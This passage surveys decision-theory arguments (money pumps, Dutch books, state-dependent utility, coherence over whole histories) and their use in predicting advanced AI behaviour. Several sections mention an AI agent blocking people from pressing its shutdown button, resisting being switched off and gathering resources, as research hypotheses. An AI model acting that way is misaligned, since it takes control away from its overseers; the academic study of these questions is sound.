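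Petersen has formal results for agents that discover new branches of the tree as they go, but only for trees without chance events. If the new branches contain no new outcomes, no further options are ruled out. If they do, the agent may have to favour one option over another even though it can't compare the two. Petersen proves a limit on this. If the outcomes are sorted into classes so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class and no two in different classes, the agent may always choose freely between at least as many options as there are classes.

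This limit doesn't apply to Nora. She can compare the letters plus $500 with both the watch and the letters alone, but she can't compare the watch with the letters alone, so her outcomes don't sort into such classes. The theorem suits cases where no improvement to either option would create a preference between them, as when an agent has no preference between any outcome in which someone presses its shutdown button and any outcome in which nobody does.

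Wentworth objected that what an agent was permitted to do at the start matters less than what it does afterwards. It might pick a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then stop people from pressing it. Petersen agreed that permitting several plans isn't enough to make an agent safe to switch off, but noted that Thornley's proposal includes further requirements.

Suppose an agent has A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A plus a dollar. It has no preference between A and B. But keeping A is worse than making both swaps, so an agent that looks ahead will always make the first swap. The memory rule then allows it to keep B or make the second swap. If A stands for running and B for being switched off, the agent will reliably get itself switched off whenever it expects a chance to restart in a better position.

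## Dutch books and money that is worth more in some states

In every pump so far, a dollar has been worth the same to the agent however things turned out. This is a substantial assumption for bets, because a bet pays in some states of the world and not in others. What someone will pay for a bet depends on how likely they think the states where it pays are, and on how much they would want the money in those states. Utility is state-dependent when it depends on the state as well as the prize.

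### From prices to beliefs

The theorem behind the Dutch book argument is only about betting prices. To reach a conclusion about beliefs, the argument needs the premise that a person who believes a statement to degree q will buy or sell a $1 bet on it for q dollars. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective theory of probability, made this true by definition.

Without such a definition, the premise can fail even when a dollar is worth the same in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers someone who must post a price on a formula that she knows is either a logical truth or a contradiction, though she can't tell which. Her evidence supports a degree of belief of about one half. But any price between $0 and $1 exposes her to a sure loss, so she may do better to guess and post either $0 or $1.

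The philosopher Brian Hedden noticed that the premise also assumes part of the conclusion. If the agent that believes both a statement and its negation to degree 0.51 buys a $1 bet on the statement for q dollars, it gains 1 − q if the statement is true and loses q if it is false. It weights both results by 0.51, so it breaks even when q is 50 cents. It also prices the bet on the negation at 50 cents, so nobody can make a Dutch book against it. It would price either bet at 51 cents only if it weighted the loss by 0.49, but it believes both the statement and its negation to degree 0.51.

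### The cyclist's prices

Suppose a cyclist thinks that rain and sun are equally likely tomorrow. She takes the bus when it rains, so an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her then. If she pays q dollars for a $1 bet on rain, she gains 1 − q dollars in rain and loses q dollars in sun. The bet is fair to her when

½ · 2 · (1 − q) = ½ · 1 · q,

which makes q equal to 2/3. By the same reasoning, her fair price for a $1 bet on sun is 1/3. The two prices add up to one, so no set of bets at these prices can guarantee her a loss. But anyone who took the prices for her beliefs would think that she expected rain.

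In general, let p(s) be the probability she gives to state s, and let m(s) be the value to her of an extra dollar in that state. Her fair price for a $1 bet on s is

p(s) · m(s) ÷ Σ p(t) · m(t),

where the sum runs over all states t. These prices add up to one whatever the values of m, provided that m is positive in every state and doesn't change over the amounts at stake. State-dependent utility therefore gives nobody an excuse for paying 51 cents on each side of the same question. That person ends up with less money in every state, which is a loss as long as they want money at all in each of them. State-dependent utility instead undermines the inference from prices to beliefs.

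The problem is worse than one misleading set of prices, because the cyclist's choices depend only on the product of probability and utility. Let u(s, x) be the utility of prize x in state s, and let q be any other set of probabilities that gives every state some chance. Then

p(s) · u(s, x) = q(s) · [p(s) ÷ q(s)] · u(s, x).

An observer can replace p with q, multiply the utilities in each state by p(s) ÷ q(s), and predict the same choices. Each row below leads to prices of 2/3 and 1/3.

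| Probability of rain | Probability of sun | Value of a dollar in rain compared with sun |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 times |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | The same |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 4 times |
| 1/10 | 9/10 | 18 times |

Savage proved that anyone who obeys his axioms acts as if they had a single set of probabilities. But Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that the probabilities are unique only if we assume that utility is the same in every state, which here means picking the second row. The cyclist obeys all the axioms whichever row is true of her, so her choices can't test the assumption.

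Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made the assumption look arbitrary in 1990 with an example about currencies. Suppose a euro will be worth $2 if the government wins an election and $1 if it loses. A trader thinks the chances are even and values dollars equally in both cases. He will pay up to half a dollar for a $1 bet on the government, but up to two-thirds of a euro for a €1 bet on it. If we infer his beliefs by assuming that money is worth the same in every state, we get a probability of one-half from the dollar bet and two-thirds from the euro bet.

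### Mr. Smith's bets

In a letter to Savage, Robert Aumann gave the example of a Mr. Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Mr. Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, so she would like to learn from his bets how likely he thinks she is to survive. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) works through four ways her death might affect him.

| If she dies, Mr. Smith will | His belief that she will survive | What his bets suggest |
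|---|---|---|
| Enjoy money half as much | 1/2 | A chance of 2/3 |
| Not care about money | 1/2 | Certainty that she will survive |
| Become more cautious about risk | 1/2 | Different things at different stakes |
| Want to own as little as possible | 2/3 | That her death is less likely than an impossible event |

In the third row, his utility for x dollars is x if she lives and √x if she dies. Suppose he can bet either on her death or on an event that has a one-in-ten chance and can happen only if she lives. If the prize is $100, he prefers to bet on the one-in-ten event, because 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × 10. If the prize is $9, he prefers to bet on her death, because 0.1 × 9 is less than 0.5 × 3.

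In the last two rows, Mr. Smith violates one of Savage's axioms, so an observer can at least tell that something is wrong. Baccelli doesn't think the violation makes him irrational, since nobody has to keep the same attitude to risk after a bereavement. In the first two rows he obeys every axiom, and his wife couldn't tell that his bets were misleading.

### Trying to recover the beliefs

Savage replied to Aumann by redescribing the outcomes, much as Broome did for Maurice. Mr. Smith's prizes would be "$50 and she is alive" and "$50 and she is dead", which can have different utilities. But Savage's theory requires preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states, so Mr. Smith would have to rank an option that gives him "$50 and she is alive" even in the state where the operation kills her. Baccelli adds that if we always redescribe outcomes like this, utility can never count as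 state-dependent, even in insurance, where economists routinely assume that it depends on a person's health.

Jacques Drèze looked instead at people who can influence the events they bet on. Suppose an archer hits the target with probability 3/4 when he tries to and 1/4 when he tries to miss. An observer who wants to use different probabilities must multiply the chance of a hit by some number A and the chance of a miss by some number B, and adjust the utilities to compensate. The new probabilities have to add up to one both when the archer tries to hit and when he tries to miss:

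¾A + ¼B = 1 and ¼A + ¾B = 1.

The only solution is A = B = 1, so the archer's bets reveal his beliefs. The cyclist can't affect the weather, so her bets give us only one equation, which has infinitely many solutions. In Baccelli's version of the result, the person's influence must produce as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states. Exerting it must also take no effort, or always the same effort, and the utility of a prize in a given state can't depend on which bet it came from. The method doesn't work in Mrs. Smith's case, because her husband can't affect the operation.

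Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking Mr. Smith about imaginary lotteries whose prizes are combinations like "$50 and she is alive". He is told the chances, so his answers reveal only his utilities. Suppose they show that money is worth half as much to him if she dies. Dividing his betting prices, 2/3 for survival and 1/3 for death, by the relative values of money, 1 and 1/2, gives 2/3 in both cases, so he must think survival and death are equally likely. The method works only if his imaginary preferences agree with his real ones within each state. It also requires him to compare outcomes that no experimenter could offer as a real choice, such as "$100 and she is alive" and "$0 and she is dead".

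In 2015, Baccelli thought that preferences of this kind were indispensable for anyone who can't influence the events, but the 2019 paper gives an exception. Suppose someone thinks the chance of rain is somewhere between 1/4 and 3/4, and values each bet by its worst case. They value a bet on rain as if the chance of rain were 1/4, and a bet on sun as if it were 3/4. This gives us the same two equations as the archer, though this person can't control the weather. So someone's bets may reveal their beliefs even if they violate expected utility theory, whereas the bets of the cyclist, who obeys it, can't.

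Baccelli acknowledges the result's limits. It again requires that utility not depend on the bet, which is nearly as strong as assuming that it doesn't depend on the state. The range from 1/4 to 3/4 may reflect a dislike of uncertainty as well as beliefs about rain. For people who maximise expected utility and can't influence events, there is still no way to infer beliefs from choices. The decision theorist Robert Nau would ask them what they believe. That seems sensible for the cyclist, but the Dutch book argument then needs a separate reason why the beliefs she reports should match her prices.

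David Christensen considered only "simple agents", who care about nothing but money and value each dollar equally. He argued that if incoherent beliefs are defective in these agents, they are defective in everyone. The encyclopedia replies that the loss shows a fault in the simple agent's beliefs and preferences taken together, and that the same beliefs might do no harm to someone with different preferences.

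### Bets that are worth less together

The archer would pay 75 cents for a $1 bet that he hits the target and 75 cents for a $1 bet that he misses, because he can try for either. If he bought both at those prices, he would spend $1.50 to get $1. But once he has the first bet, the second only raises his expected winnings from 75 cents to a dollar, so he will pay no more than 25 cents for it.

Frederic Schick pointed out in 1986 that a person may find each of several bets worth its price without thinking that the whole set is worth the sum of the prices. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, traces the objection to Henry Kyburg in 1978. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus home. They would accept either of two $2 bets, but not both, since they might then have to walk.

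The objection matters most for the law that the probabilities of two incompatible statements add up to the probability that one or the other is true. To exploit a violation, the bookmaker trades separate bets on each statement against a single bet on "one or the other". Armendt sees a person who takes these trades as of two minds about the same option. Ramsey thought that such a person's choices would "depend on the precise form in which the options were offered". That criticism applies to the shopper with two prices for the same beef, but not to the bus passenger, who agrees on what the two bets pay together and denies only that their joint value is the sum of what each would be worth alone.

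A bookmaker could answer the objection by keeping the stakes small, or by paying in units of utility. The values of bets in those units add up for someone who maximises expected utility. But this assumes much of the theory that Dutch books and money pumps are meant to support.

Schick's point also lets the agent escape exploitation by remembering past choices, in a way that is easier to defend than most. Suppose someone has paid 51 cents for a $1 bet on a statement and is then offered a $1 bet on its negation at the same price. If they refuse, they will end up either 49 cents ahead or 51 cents behind. If they accept, they will certainly lose 2 cents. They can refuse because of the first bet without violating separability, since they still own that bet and it affects what they will have at the end. By contrast, the agent at node 3 of the Upfront Money Pump no longer had the offers it had refused.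 However, if people can refuse for this reason, the price they will pay for a bet depends on which other bets they hold, so no single price measures their belief.

### Books spread over time

The escape is harder when the person's beliefs change between bets. Conditionalization is the rule that someone who learns E, and nothing more, should believe A to the degree they previously believed it on the supposition of E:

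new P(A) = old P(A given E) = old P(A and E) ÷ old P(E).

David Lewis devised a Dutch book against people who plan to break this rule, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. Suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that her barometer will fall tonight, and a 3/4 chance of rain tomorrow if it does. But she plans to give rain a probability of only 1/2 if she sees the barometer fall. This evening a bookmaker sells her three bets.

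| Bet | Price | What she gets if the barometer falls | What she gets if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 if it falls and then rains | $3 | $4, by selling the bet back | $0 |
| $6 if it doesn't fall | $3 | $0 | $6 |
| $2 if it falls | $1 | $2 | $0 |
| Total | $7 | $6 | $6 |

She considers every price fair when the bookmaker offers it, and she loses $1 either way. If she knows the whole scheme, she can avoid the loss by looking ahead. She expects to sell the first bet for $4 if the barometer falls, so it is worth only $2 to her this evening, and she won't pay $3. A persistent bookmaker who improves each bet slightly for her can still exploit her even if she looks ahead, as in the brainwashing case.

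Suppose she has bought all three bets and the barometer has fallen. If she keeps the first bet, she will end up $3 ahead if it rains and $5 behind if it doesn't. She now thinks these results equally likely, so keeping the bet is worth as much to her as the sure loss of $1, and she will sell for a bonus of one cent. The money she paid earlier is gone whatever she does, so remembering it gives her no reason to refuse if she respects separability. She could instead be resolute and refuse to sell for less than $6, the price her original beliefs would have set. But she would then bet exactly as conditionalization requires while believing something else, and her prices would again fail to reflect her beliefs.

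The argument rules out less than it first appears to. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookmaker needs to know in advance how someone will change their mind, so a person who breaks the rule without planning to is safe. Dmitri Gallow found that following the rule can itself lead to a sure loss when the things one might learn overlap. Suppose a hidden card is equally likely to be a jack, a queen or a king, and an informant will truthfully say either "jack or queen" or "queen or king". Someone who conditionalizes on whichever statement they hear will raise the probability of a queen from 1/3 to 1/2. A bookmaker can therefore buy from them, for $2 today, a bet that pays $6 if the card is a queen, and sell it back for $3 tomorrow. Catonini and Lanzani (2022) have since studied agents that are offered a bet after every discovery, and linked avoiding a sure loss to Bayesian updating.

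Reflection is a stronger demand. It requires people to trust their future opinions, so that for any future time and any number r,

P(A, given that I will then believe A to degree r) = r.

The woman who fears brainwashing violates Reflection, and van Fraassen showed in 1984 that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against anyone who does. But some people are clearly right to violate it. William Talbott describes someone who is nearly certain she had spaghetti last night because she remembers it. She eats spaghetti about one day in ten, so a year from now, when she has forgotten the meal, she will probably assign a probability of 0.1 to having eaten spaghetti that night. Reflection requires her to doubt her memory today on the supposition that she will lose it later.

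Philosophers have looked for a way to separate this book from the others. Briggs noticed that the bets against someone who breaks conditionalization lose money in every possible world, while those against someone who breaks Reflection lose only in worlds where the person has the beliefs in question. On this view, the Reflection book shows only that the person suspects their future self of being unreasonable. Anna Mahtani objects that Briggs's test misclassifies some other cases of self-doubt. Any better test would have to appeal to something besides the sure loss, since the person with the spaghetti faces a sure loss too.

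### Offering everything at once

If the ways to avoid exploitation depend on choices being spread over time, an exploiter might do better to offer a single choice. In 2013, Gustafsson proposed that the dean let the academic choose among all three contracts at once. The academic then has no past offers to remember or plan to keep. Because their preferences are cyclic, they will prefer some other contract to whichever one they pick.

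Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, replies that the argument assumes preferences between pairs determine what to choose from all three options. Maurice's preferences don't, since he can happily pick Rome from the full list. Levy extends the point to people whose cyclic preferences have no excuse like Maurice's. Rationality may require Herb to treat "Fiat rather than Renault" and "Fiat rather than Volkswagen" alike, but a choice among all three shares is a different context, and he may have a different preference there. Levy claims only that this argument fails to show what is wrong with Herb, not that Herb is rational.

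Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, goes further and argues that a single choice can't involve a cycle. Whichever contract the academic picks is the one they most prefer, so a cycle can appear only over several choices. Memory and resolve would then still matter, because people use them to notice a cycle and stop. Piper's argument depends on the view that preferences exist only as choices reveal them. If the academic can already prefer A to B, B to C and C to A before choosing anything, as Gustafsson supposes, the argument doesn't apply, though Levy's still does.

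When the academic chooses once instead of over time, they get a contract without losing any money, so they can no longer be criticized for paying for what they could have kept for free. Rabinowicz doubts that exploitation over time proves irrationality. He thinks that falling for a Dutch book offered all at once would prove it, but that this is hardly going to happen to anyone with "a modicum of logical insight".

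### The climber and the wheel

State-dependence can also interfere with money pumps that use chance. In 2010, Gustafsson extended the money pump to people whose preferences are not cyclic, but who are indifferent between a and b and between b and c, yet prefer a to c. His pump uses three bets on a wheel with three colours.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | a | b | c |
| Bet 2 | b | c | a |
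| Bet 3 | c | a | b |

Bet 2 is better than Bet 1 if the wheel stops on green, and just as good otherwise. In the same way, Bet 3 is better than Bet 2 on blue, and Bet 1 is better than Bet 3 on red. Someone who prefers one bet to another whenever it is sometimes better and never worse therefore has cyclic preferences, which an exploiter can use.

Mongin (2012) objects in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that preferences may vary with the events that decide the bets. A climber is choosing among three mountains for next year and doesn't know how fit he will be. He will find them all equally dull if his fitness is excellent, and equally horrendous if it is mediocre. He will prefer the highest to the lowest only if his fitness is fair, and even then he won't be able to tell either from the middle one. Bets on his fitness then produce one strict preference instead of three, so there is no cycle.

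The exploiter could go back to the wheel, assuming that the climber doesn't care about colours. Mongin answers that a full description of the states must include both colour and fitness, which makes nine states, and that the climber's preferences still vary among the states within each colour. But the cycle returns even with nine states. Bet 2 is better than Bet 1 if the wheel stops on green and the climber's fitness is fair, and just as good in the other eight states. The other two comparisons work the same way.

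Mongin's objection has more force if the climber's preferences reverse. Suppose he would prefer the lowest mountain to the highest if his fitness were mediocre. Each bet would then be better than the next in one state and worse in another, so the principle about bets that are never worse would not rank them. Gustafsson could still ask the climber to weigh the possible levels of fitness before comparing the mountains, and build the cycle from the resulting preferences. But Gustafsson would then need a principle closer to Independence, which someone who doubts expected utility theory has no reason to grant.

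## Whether utility over whole histories rules anything out

The cyclist's bets fitted many pairings of beliefs and utilities, but every pairing assigned her utilities to money and the weather. An observer who can also choose what to assign utilities to has far more freedom. If utilities are assigned to whole histories, each recording everything the agent sees and does, then any behaviour is optimal under some utility function, even paying to go round in a circle for ever. This extends Broome's emptiness problem from preference cycles to behaviour in general. The problem matters in the study of artificial intelligence because people have used money pumps to predict how very capable machines will act.

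### A utility function for any behaviour

The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a simple construction. A policy is a rule that says what the agent does next after any history so far. Call the agent's policy π, and give each complete history h the utility

U(h) = 1 if every act in h is the one π prescribes at that point, and 0 otherwise.

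It is easy to prove that π maximises expected utility:

1. An agent that follows π does what π prescribes whatever it observes. Every history that can result has utility 1, so the expected utility is 1.
2. The expected utility of any other policy is the probability that all its acts match those of π, which can't be more than 1.
3. So no policy does better than π, and a policy that has any chance of departing from π does worse.

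Shah's own version gives the agent 1 unit for each step at which it follows π. This works if the series never ends, but it can fail if the agent can end it. Suppose π says to switch off at the first step, but to work normally if still running after that. Over ten steps, switching off earns 1 unit, while disobeying once and then working normally earns 9. The all-or-nothing version avoids this problem.

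*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes training machines on a reward function that captures what users intend, and uses a similar construction to show that such a function exists. If there are any histories in which the machine behaves as intended, a function can reward exactly those.

An agent might pay $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, and then start again. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a traveller like this as an example of incoherence in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. But if we assign utility 1 to the history in which the agent keeps circling and 0 to every other history, staying in San Francisco with its money is worth nothing to it. The $150 it spends on each lap buys the only thing it values, which it couldn't have had for free, so this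 is not a money pump. AI Impacts, a research group, imagines an airline claiming to have money pumped a customer, who isn't worried because they wanted the trip.

### Behaviour and preferences

Shah argues that the construction does not show that the axioms of expected utility theory forbid nothing, because it starts from a policy, while most of the axioms are about lotteries. If the world contains no chance and we see the agent choose one history, the axioms require only a transitive ranking, and we can always rank the chosen history first.

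In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) presents the theorem that derives expected utility from the four axioms about preferences. The outcomes may be whole histories, but the agent must be able to compare any two lotteries over them. Some preferences between whole histories then violate the axioms. Suppose that in one history the traveller circles for ever, in another it stays in San Francisco, and in a third it moves to Berkeley and stays there. The traveller violates transitivity if it prefers circling to staying in San Francisco, staying in San Francisco to moving, and moving to circling. It violates Independence if it prefers circling to staying in San Francisco, but prefers an even chance of staying in San Francisco or moving to an even chance of circling or moving. Adding more detail to the histories doesn't remove these violations, because the histories are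 already complete.

So every policy maximises some utility function, but not every set of preferences fits one. The all-fitting function can also misdescribe the preferences of an agent whose behaviour it matches. It gives a history that departs from π once, over something trivial, the same value as one that departs from π at every step. An agent that follows π might still much prefer the first history.

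However, only one history of the universe ever happens, so it is hard to see how anyone could observe an agent violating the axioms in this way. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo points out that the theorem concerns hypothetical preferences at a single time, whereas predictions about machines concern what they do over time.

If outcomes are whole histories, a choice between two acts can't directly violate independence, which is about lotteries that share a component. In the rich Allais lottery, tickets 1 to 89 pay $1M whichever option the agent picks, so we could normally ignore that prize when comparing the options. But if outcomes are histories, one option leads to "$1M after choosing the safe option" and the other to "$1M after choosing the risky option", so the options have no outcome in common. The same holds for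 any two acts available at the same moment, because the history records which act the agent chose.

### Outcomes that no lottery could contain

Representation theorems, which derive a utility function from axioms, also need a large set of lotteries. The standard proof assigns a utility to an outcome by finding the odds at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery over the best and worst outcomes. This requires that any outcome can be a prize in a lottery and that any lottery can be an option in a choice.

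Outcomes that record the menu or the decision tree don't meet this requirement. For example, nobody can choose between "receiving $1M when nothing else was on offer" and another option, because the other option would make the description false. Similarly, a history in which nobody ever draws lots can't be a prize in a lottery. Savage's reply to Aumann about Mr. Smith's bets had the same problem.

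One response is to ask for the agent's preferences anyway, as Dreier did when he asked what Maurice would want if staying at home couldn't be cowardly. The axioms then apply, and they rule out some answers. But a money pump can't support the axioms here, because an exploiter's offers would become part of the history, and so the exploiter can't offer a history without them. Gustafsson's premise that the decision tree is possible therefore fails, and an agent can't lose anything by having cyclic preferences over such histories.

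Another response is to allow only lotteries that could really occur. The proof may then lack the gambles it needs to assign utilities.

A more promising approach is to leave some things out of the history. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines the idea that we can express any goal as maximising a single reward signal. In that paper, a history contains only the agent's observations and acts, and preferences compare probability distributions over histories. Because some goals have no end date, one policy counts as at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, the agent always likes the first policy's distribution over histories so far at least as much as the second's.

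Every lottery over histories like these is possible, because we can build any distribution by choosing the probability of each observation and act given what came before. But many choices between lotteries remain impossible. If the first thing an agent observes is the weather, it can never choose between a history that starts with rain and one that starts with sun. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* also needs several further assumptions to get from preferences over histories to a reward signal.

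### Valuing only where things end

A theorist can make coherence more demanding by limiting what the utility depends on. Wentworth and Lorell, who argued that agents would complete their preferences, proved a small theorem of this kind. In their setup, the world runs for a fixed number of steps, and the agent's action at each step determines the next state with no randomness. The agent's policy depends only on the current state and the time, and the agent values only the final state. They proved that some policies can't be optimal unless the agent values every final state equally.

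Suppose, for example, that travel is free and the traveller has one step left, in which it can stay put or go to any other city. From San Francisco it would go to San Jose, so San Jose must be at least as good as the other two cities. From San Jose it would go to Berkeley, and from Berkeley to San Francisco, so the same is true of those two cities. All three must therefore be equally good.

If travel costs $50 and the final state includes the agent's money, we can say more. Let F(m), J(m) and B(m) be the values of ending in San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley with m dollars. If the agent would always pay for the next trip, then

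F(m) ≤ J(m − 50) ≤ B(m − 100) ≤ F(m − 150).

So the agent likes San Francisco with $150 less at least as much as San Francisco with the money. No agent that prefers to end up with more money can have this policy. This gives the money pump's conclusion without an exploiter or a series of offers.

The general proof works backward from the end:

1. Give each state at each earlier step the value of the best final state the agent can still reach from it.
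2. Suppose that at a given step the agent would go from one state to A when it could go to B, and from another state to B when it could go to A. If the policy is optimal, A and B must have the same value.
3. The final states that the policy reaches from A and from B must therefore be equally good.
4. If a chain of such equalities connects all the final states, they are all equally good. Otherwise the final states fall into separate groups, and we can rank the groups so that the policy is optimal.

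The result no longer holds if earlier steps can carry any reward. If the final states have values between 0 and 1, and the agent receives 10 for each step at which it follows a given policy, then departing from that policy loses at least 10 and gains at most 1. Any policy can therefore again be made optimal.

Part of the result still holds if the earlier rewards are limited. Suppose these rewards are never negative and can't add up to more than R along any path. If the agent's choices conflict as in step 2, the two final states can differ in value by at most R. Conflicting choices therefore show that the agent is nearly indifferent between the endings when R is small, but they show very little when R is large. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence is informative about agents that act now mainly for distant results.

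Even in this setting, an observer can't find a conflict by watching the agent once, because the conflicting choices occur at the same step but in different states, and the agent is in only one state at each step. After a single run, we can always suppose that the agent most prefers the state it ended up in. To find a conflict, we have to run the agent several times from different states or know its policy. In a later exchange with Wentworth, Shah agreed that expected utility theory isn't empty when we know what an agent would do in other circumstances. But he was criticizing an argument that assumes only that a machine is intelligent, which doesn't tell us its policy.

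The theorem also doesn't cover uncertainty. An agent that doesn't know which state it is in may go somewhere to learn something or to leave itself a note.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a related result about sets of policies when rewards attach to states. If two policies are optimal, so is any policy that copies one of them in some states and the other in the rest. Suppose an agent can turn left or right at each of two junctions. If always turning left and always turning right are both optimal, turning left at one junction and right at the other must be optimal too. But an agent with utility over whole histories can care about consistency for its own sake, so that always turning left and always turning right are the only optimal policies.

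### The shirt for next Monday

A money pump can work even if utility doesn't depend on a single final state. fbacus, a participant in an online discussion of decision theory, gives the example of someone who likes to wear a red shirt on weekdays and a green one at weekends. This person pays $1 to swap shirts every Saturday and another $1 to swap back every Monday, and so gets the shirt they want each day. If the outcomes were just "red shirt" and "green shirt", they would seem to be paying $2 a week to end up with the shirt they started with.

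Now suppose that for a weekday they also prefer yellow to red and green to yellow, and still prefer red to green. They hold a ticket for a red shirt next Monday, swap it for a yellow ticket, swap that for a green one, and then pay $1 for the original red ticket. They end up with the ticket they started with and $1 less. The day of the week no longer explains the difference, because every ticket is for Monday.

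The same can happen with whole weeks. Suppose each ticket fixes the shirt for each of the seven days, always with green at the weekend, and the wearer has the same cycle of preferences among a red, a yellow and a green working week. A seller can then use the Upfront Money Pump, with the red week as A, the green week as B and the yellow week as C. Even if the wearer knows about all the offers and looks ahead, they will pay $1 at once to keep the red week they started with.

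This works only if the wearer doesn't care about the trading itself. Someone who distinguishes "a red week" from "a red week after refusing a green one" can escape as Herb did. fbacus thinks we can safely assume that people don't usually care about such things, but this is an assumption about people that no axiom guarantees.

fbacus would treat the endless traveller in the same way. It may enjoy every lap, but we can ask it today whether it wants to spend next month circling, staying or moving. If its preferences between those three months are cyclic, somebody can exploit it, however much it enjoys travelling.

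### What coherence predicts about machines

Yudkowsky's prediction is more modest than many arguments that cite it. In the summary that Ngo quotes, he says that powerful optimisation should remove wasteful behaviour if people can spot it and avoiding it takes little computation. Other things being equal, we therefore shouldn't expect to predict any particular violation of coherence by a highly optimised machine. He doesn't claim to know what the machine will want, and coherence alone doesn't settle this: three pizza toppings can be consistently ranked in six ways, and any of these rankings prevents an agent from paying to trade in circles.

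Shah accepts that a very capable machine will probably look coherent to us, but he objects to the further step from coherence to dangerous goals. A robot that only twitches also maximises a utility function, so he rejects the common argument that a machine which maximises expected utility will pursue some goal in the world, gather resources for it and resist being switched off. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that Shah's argument is technically sound, but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and having goals.

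Ngo argues that if outcomes are whole histories, no behaviour is incoherent, and if they are states of the world at a single moment, coherence rules out sensible goals. For example, someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, but no single moment need contain enough evidence to show whether they succeeded. An agent also never returns to exactly the same state. The traveller, for instance, comes back to San Francisco older and with new memories. Ngo concludes that formal coherence is a poor guide to real behaviour. He has since said that he is no longer confident in his two definitions, though he stands by the general argument.

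There are options between defining utility over moments and defining it over whole histories. We could add one item to the description of the state, recording whether somebody has read the book every year so far. The author's goal then depends on the final state, and the traveller still has no reason under this description to go round in circles. The added item is a fact about the past, which needn't leave any physical trace. But the axioms don't limit us to one item, so Ngo is right that the prediction doesn't follow from them alone.

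Thornley objects to an earlier step in the argument. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he denies that any theorem shows that agents must either maximise expected utility or pursue dominated strategies. An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid a sure loss by following his memory rule.

*Let's look for coherence theorems* tests a precise version of the disputed claim and finds a counterexample that has nothing to do with incomplete preferences. A player can refuse to play and get 0. Otherwise, the player counts up from zero and stops at a number. If it matches a hidden whole number, the player gets −1, and if it doesn't, the player gets 1. Refusing isn't dominated, because any number the player picks might be the hidden one. But no expected utility maximiser refuses. Let winning be worth a and losing −b, compared with 0 for refusing. The probabilities of infinitely many numbers can't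 all be large, so for some number n the chance p of a match is less than a ÷ (a + b). Then

(1 − p)·a − p·b > 0,

and picking n is better than refusing.

The player in the game may count for any length of time, and *Let's look for coherence theorems* leaves open whether the claim holds when there is a limit. In the discussion that followed, one critic suggested that counterexamples would become rare in a complicated world if the agent's preferences stayed simple. Nobody in the exchange proved this or settled how to measure complexity.

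AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour, but expects some pressure on agents to become more coherent. Levine gives a similar reason in the most recent of these contributions. An agent that pays to trade around a cycle ends up poorer, so competition may favour agents that we can model as maximising something. This claim about selection depends on what the competition rewards. If survival depends on money, agents that keep paying to go around the cycle will be at a disadvantage even though they maximise a utility function.

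Competition may not produce exact maximisers either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a result by Camara that agents can efficiently compute choices that satisfy the axioms for certain simple classes of utility function, but have to approximate for a large class of others. A machine with limited computing power might therefore do better by tolerating some incoherence. The paper also argues that we can predict little from coherence alone, and that stronger predictions usually require limits on the possible utility functions.

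### Where the predictions come from

Simplicity seems a natural limit, but a simple policy needn't have a goal in any interesting sense. A machine that responded arbitrarily to every history would need a table with an entry for each one. After 300 yes-or-no observations there are more possible histories than atoms in the observable universe, so nobody will build such a machine. But the twitching robot, which has no interesting goal, needs only a very short program.

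It helps to compare the length of the goal with the length of the policy. "Win at chess" is much shorter than a list of good moves for every position, so the goal tells us a lot about what a strong player will do. "Twitch" is as long as the robot's whole policy, so calling it a goal adds no information about what the robot will do.

But a short utility function may still be about acts. A trading program's goal could be to make whatever trade earns the most, or no trade if that one is illegal. Bill Hibbard points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that utility functions can express preferences that come from rules like this one. So even if capable machines have simple utility functions, they may care about more than the final state of the world.

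We get more predictions if we fix in advance what counts as an outcome. Suppose an agent makes ten turns, each left or right, and we say beforehand that it cares only about the number of left turns. There are 1,024 possible sequences. If five left turns is best, 252 of these sequences are equally good, and the agent shouldn't pay anything to change the order of its turns. If it does pay, either we were wrong about what it cares about or it is incoherent. If we had instead let its utility depend on the whole history, no such payment could have proved us wrong.

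Fixed outcomes also help us find out what an agent believes. Levine describes an agent choosing between two treatments, where a hidden condition determines which one works. Suppose treatment A can work only if the condition is present, and treatment B only if it is absent. An experimenter varies the chance that the condition is present and finds that the agent switches from B to A when the chance reaches one in four. If the agent cares only about curing the patient, it must think A is three times as likely to succeed when the condition is present as B is when it is absent. But if we don't know what the agent cares about, we face the same difficulty as with the cyclist's bets, because the agent might think the treatments equally effective and value a cure by A three times as much as a cure by B. Levine reports a theorem by Richens and Everitt that extends this method to a whole model of the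 relevant causes, provided the utility function is known and the agent performs nearly optimally under many interventions.

Even if we specify the outcomes in advance, we may specify the wrong ones. A thermostat seems to have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature. But as Levine notes, if somebody connects its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will respond to a cold room by making it colder. The prediction fails, and we learn that "keeping the room warm" described the thermostat only in its usual surroundings. The utility function that fits any behavior would never have failed like this, because we would have written it after seeing what the thermostat did.

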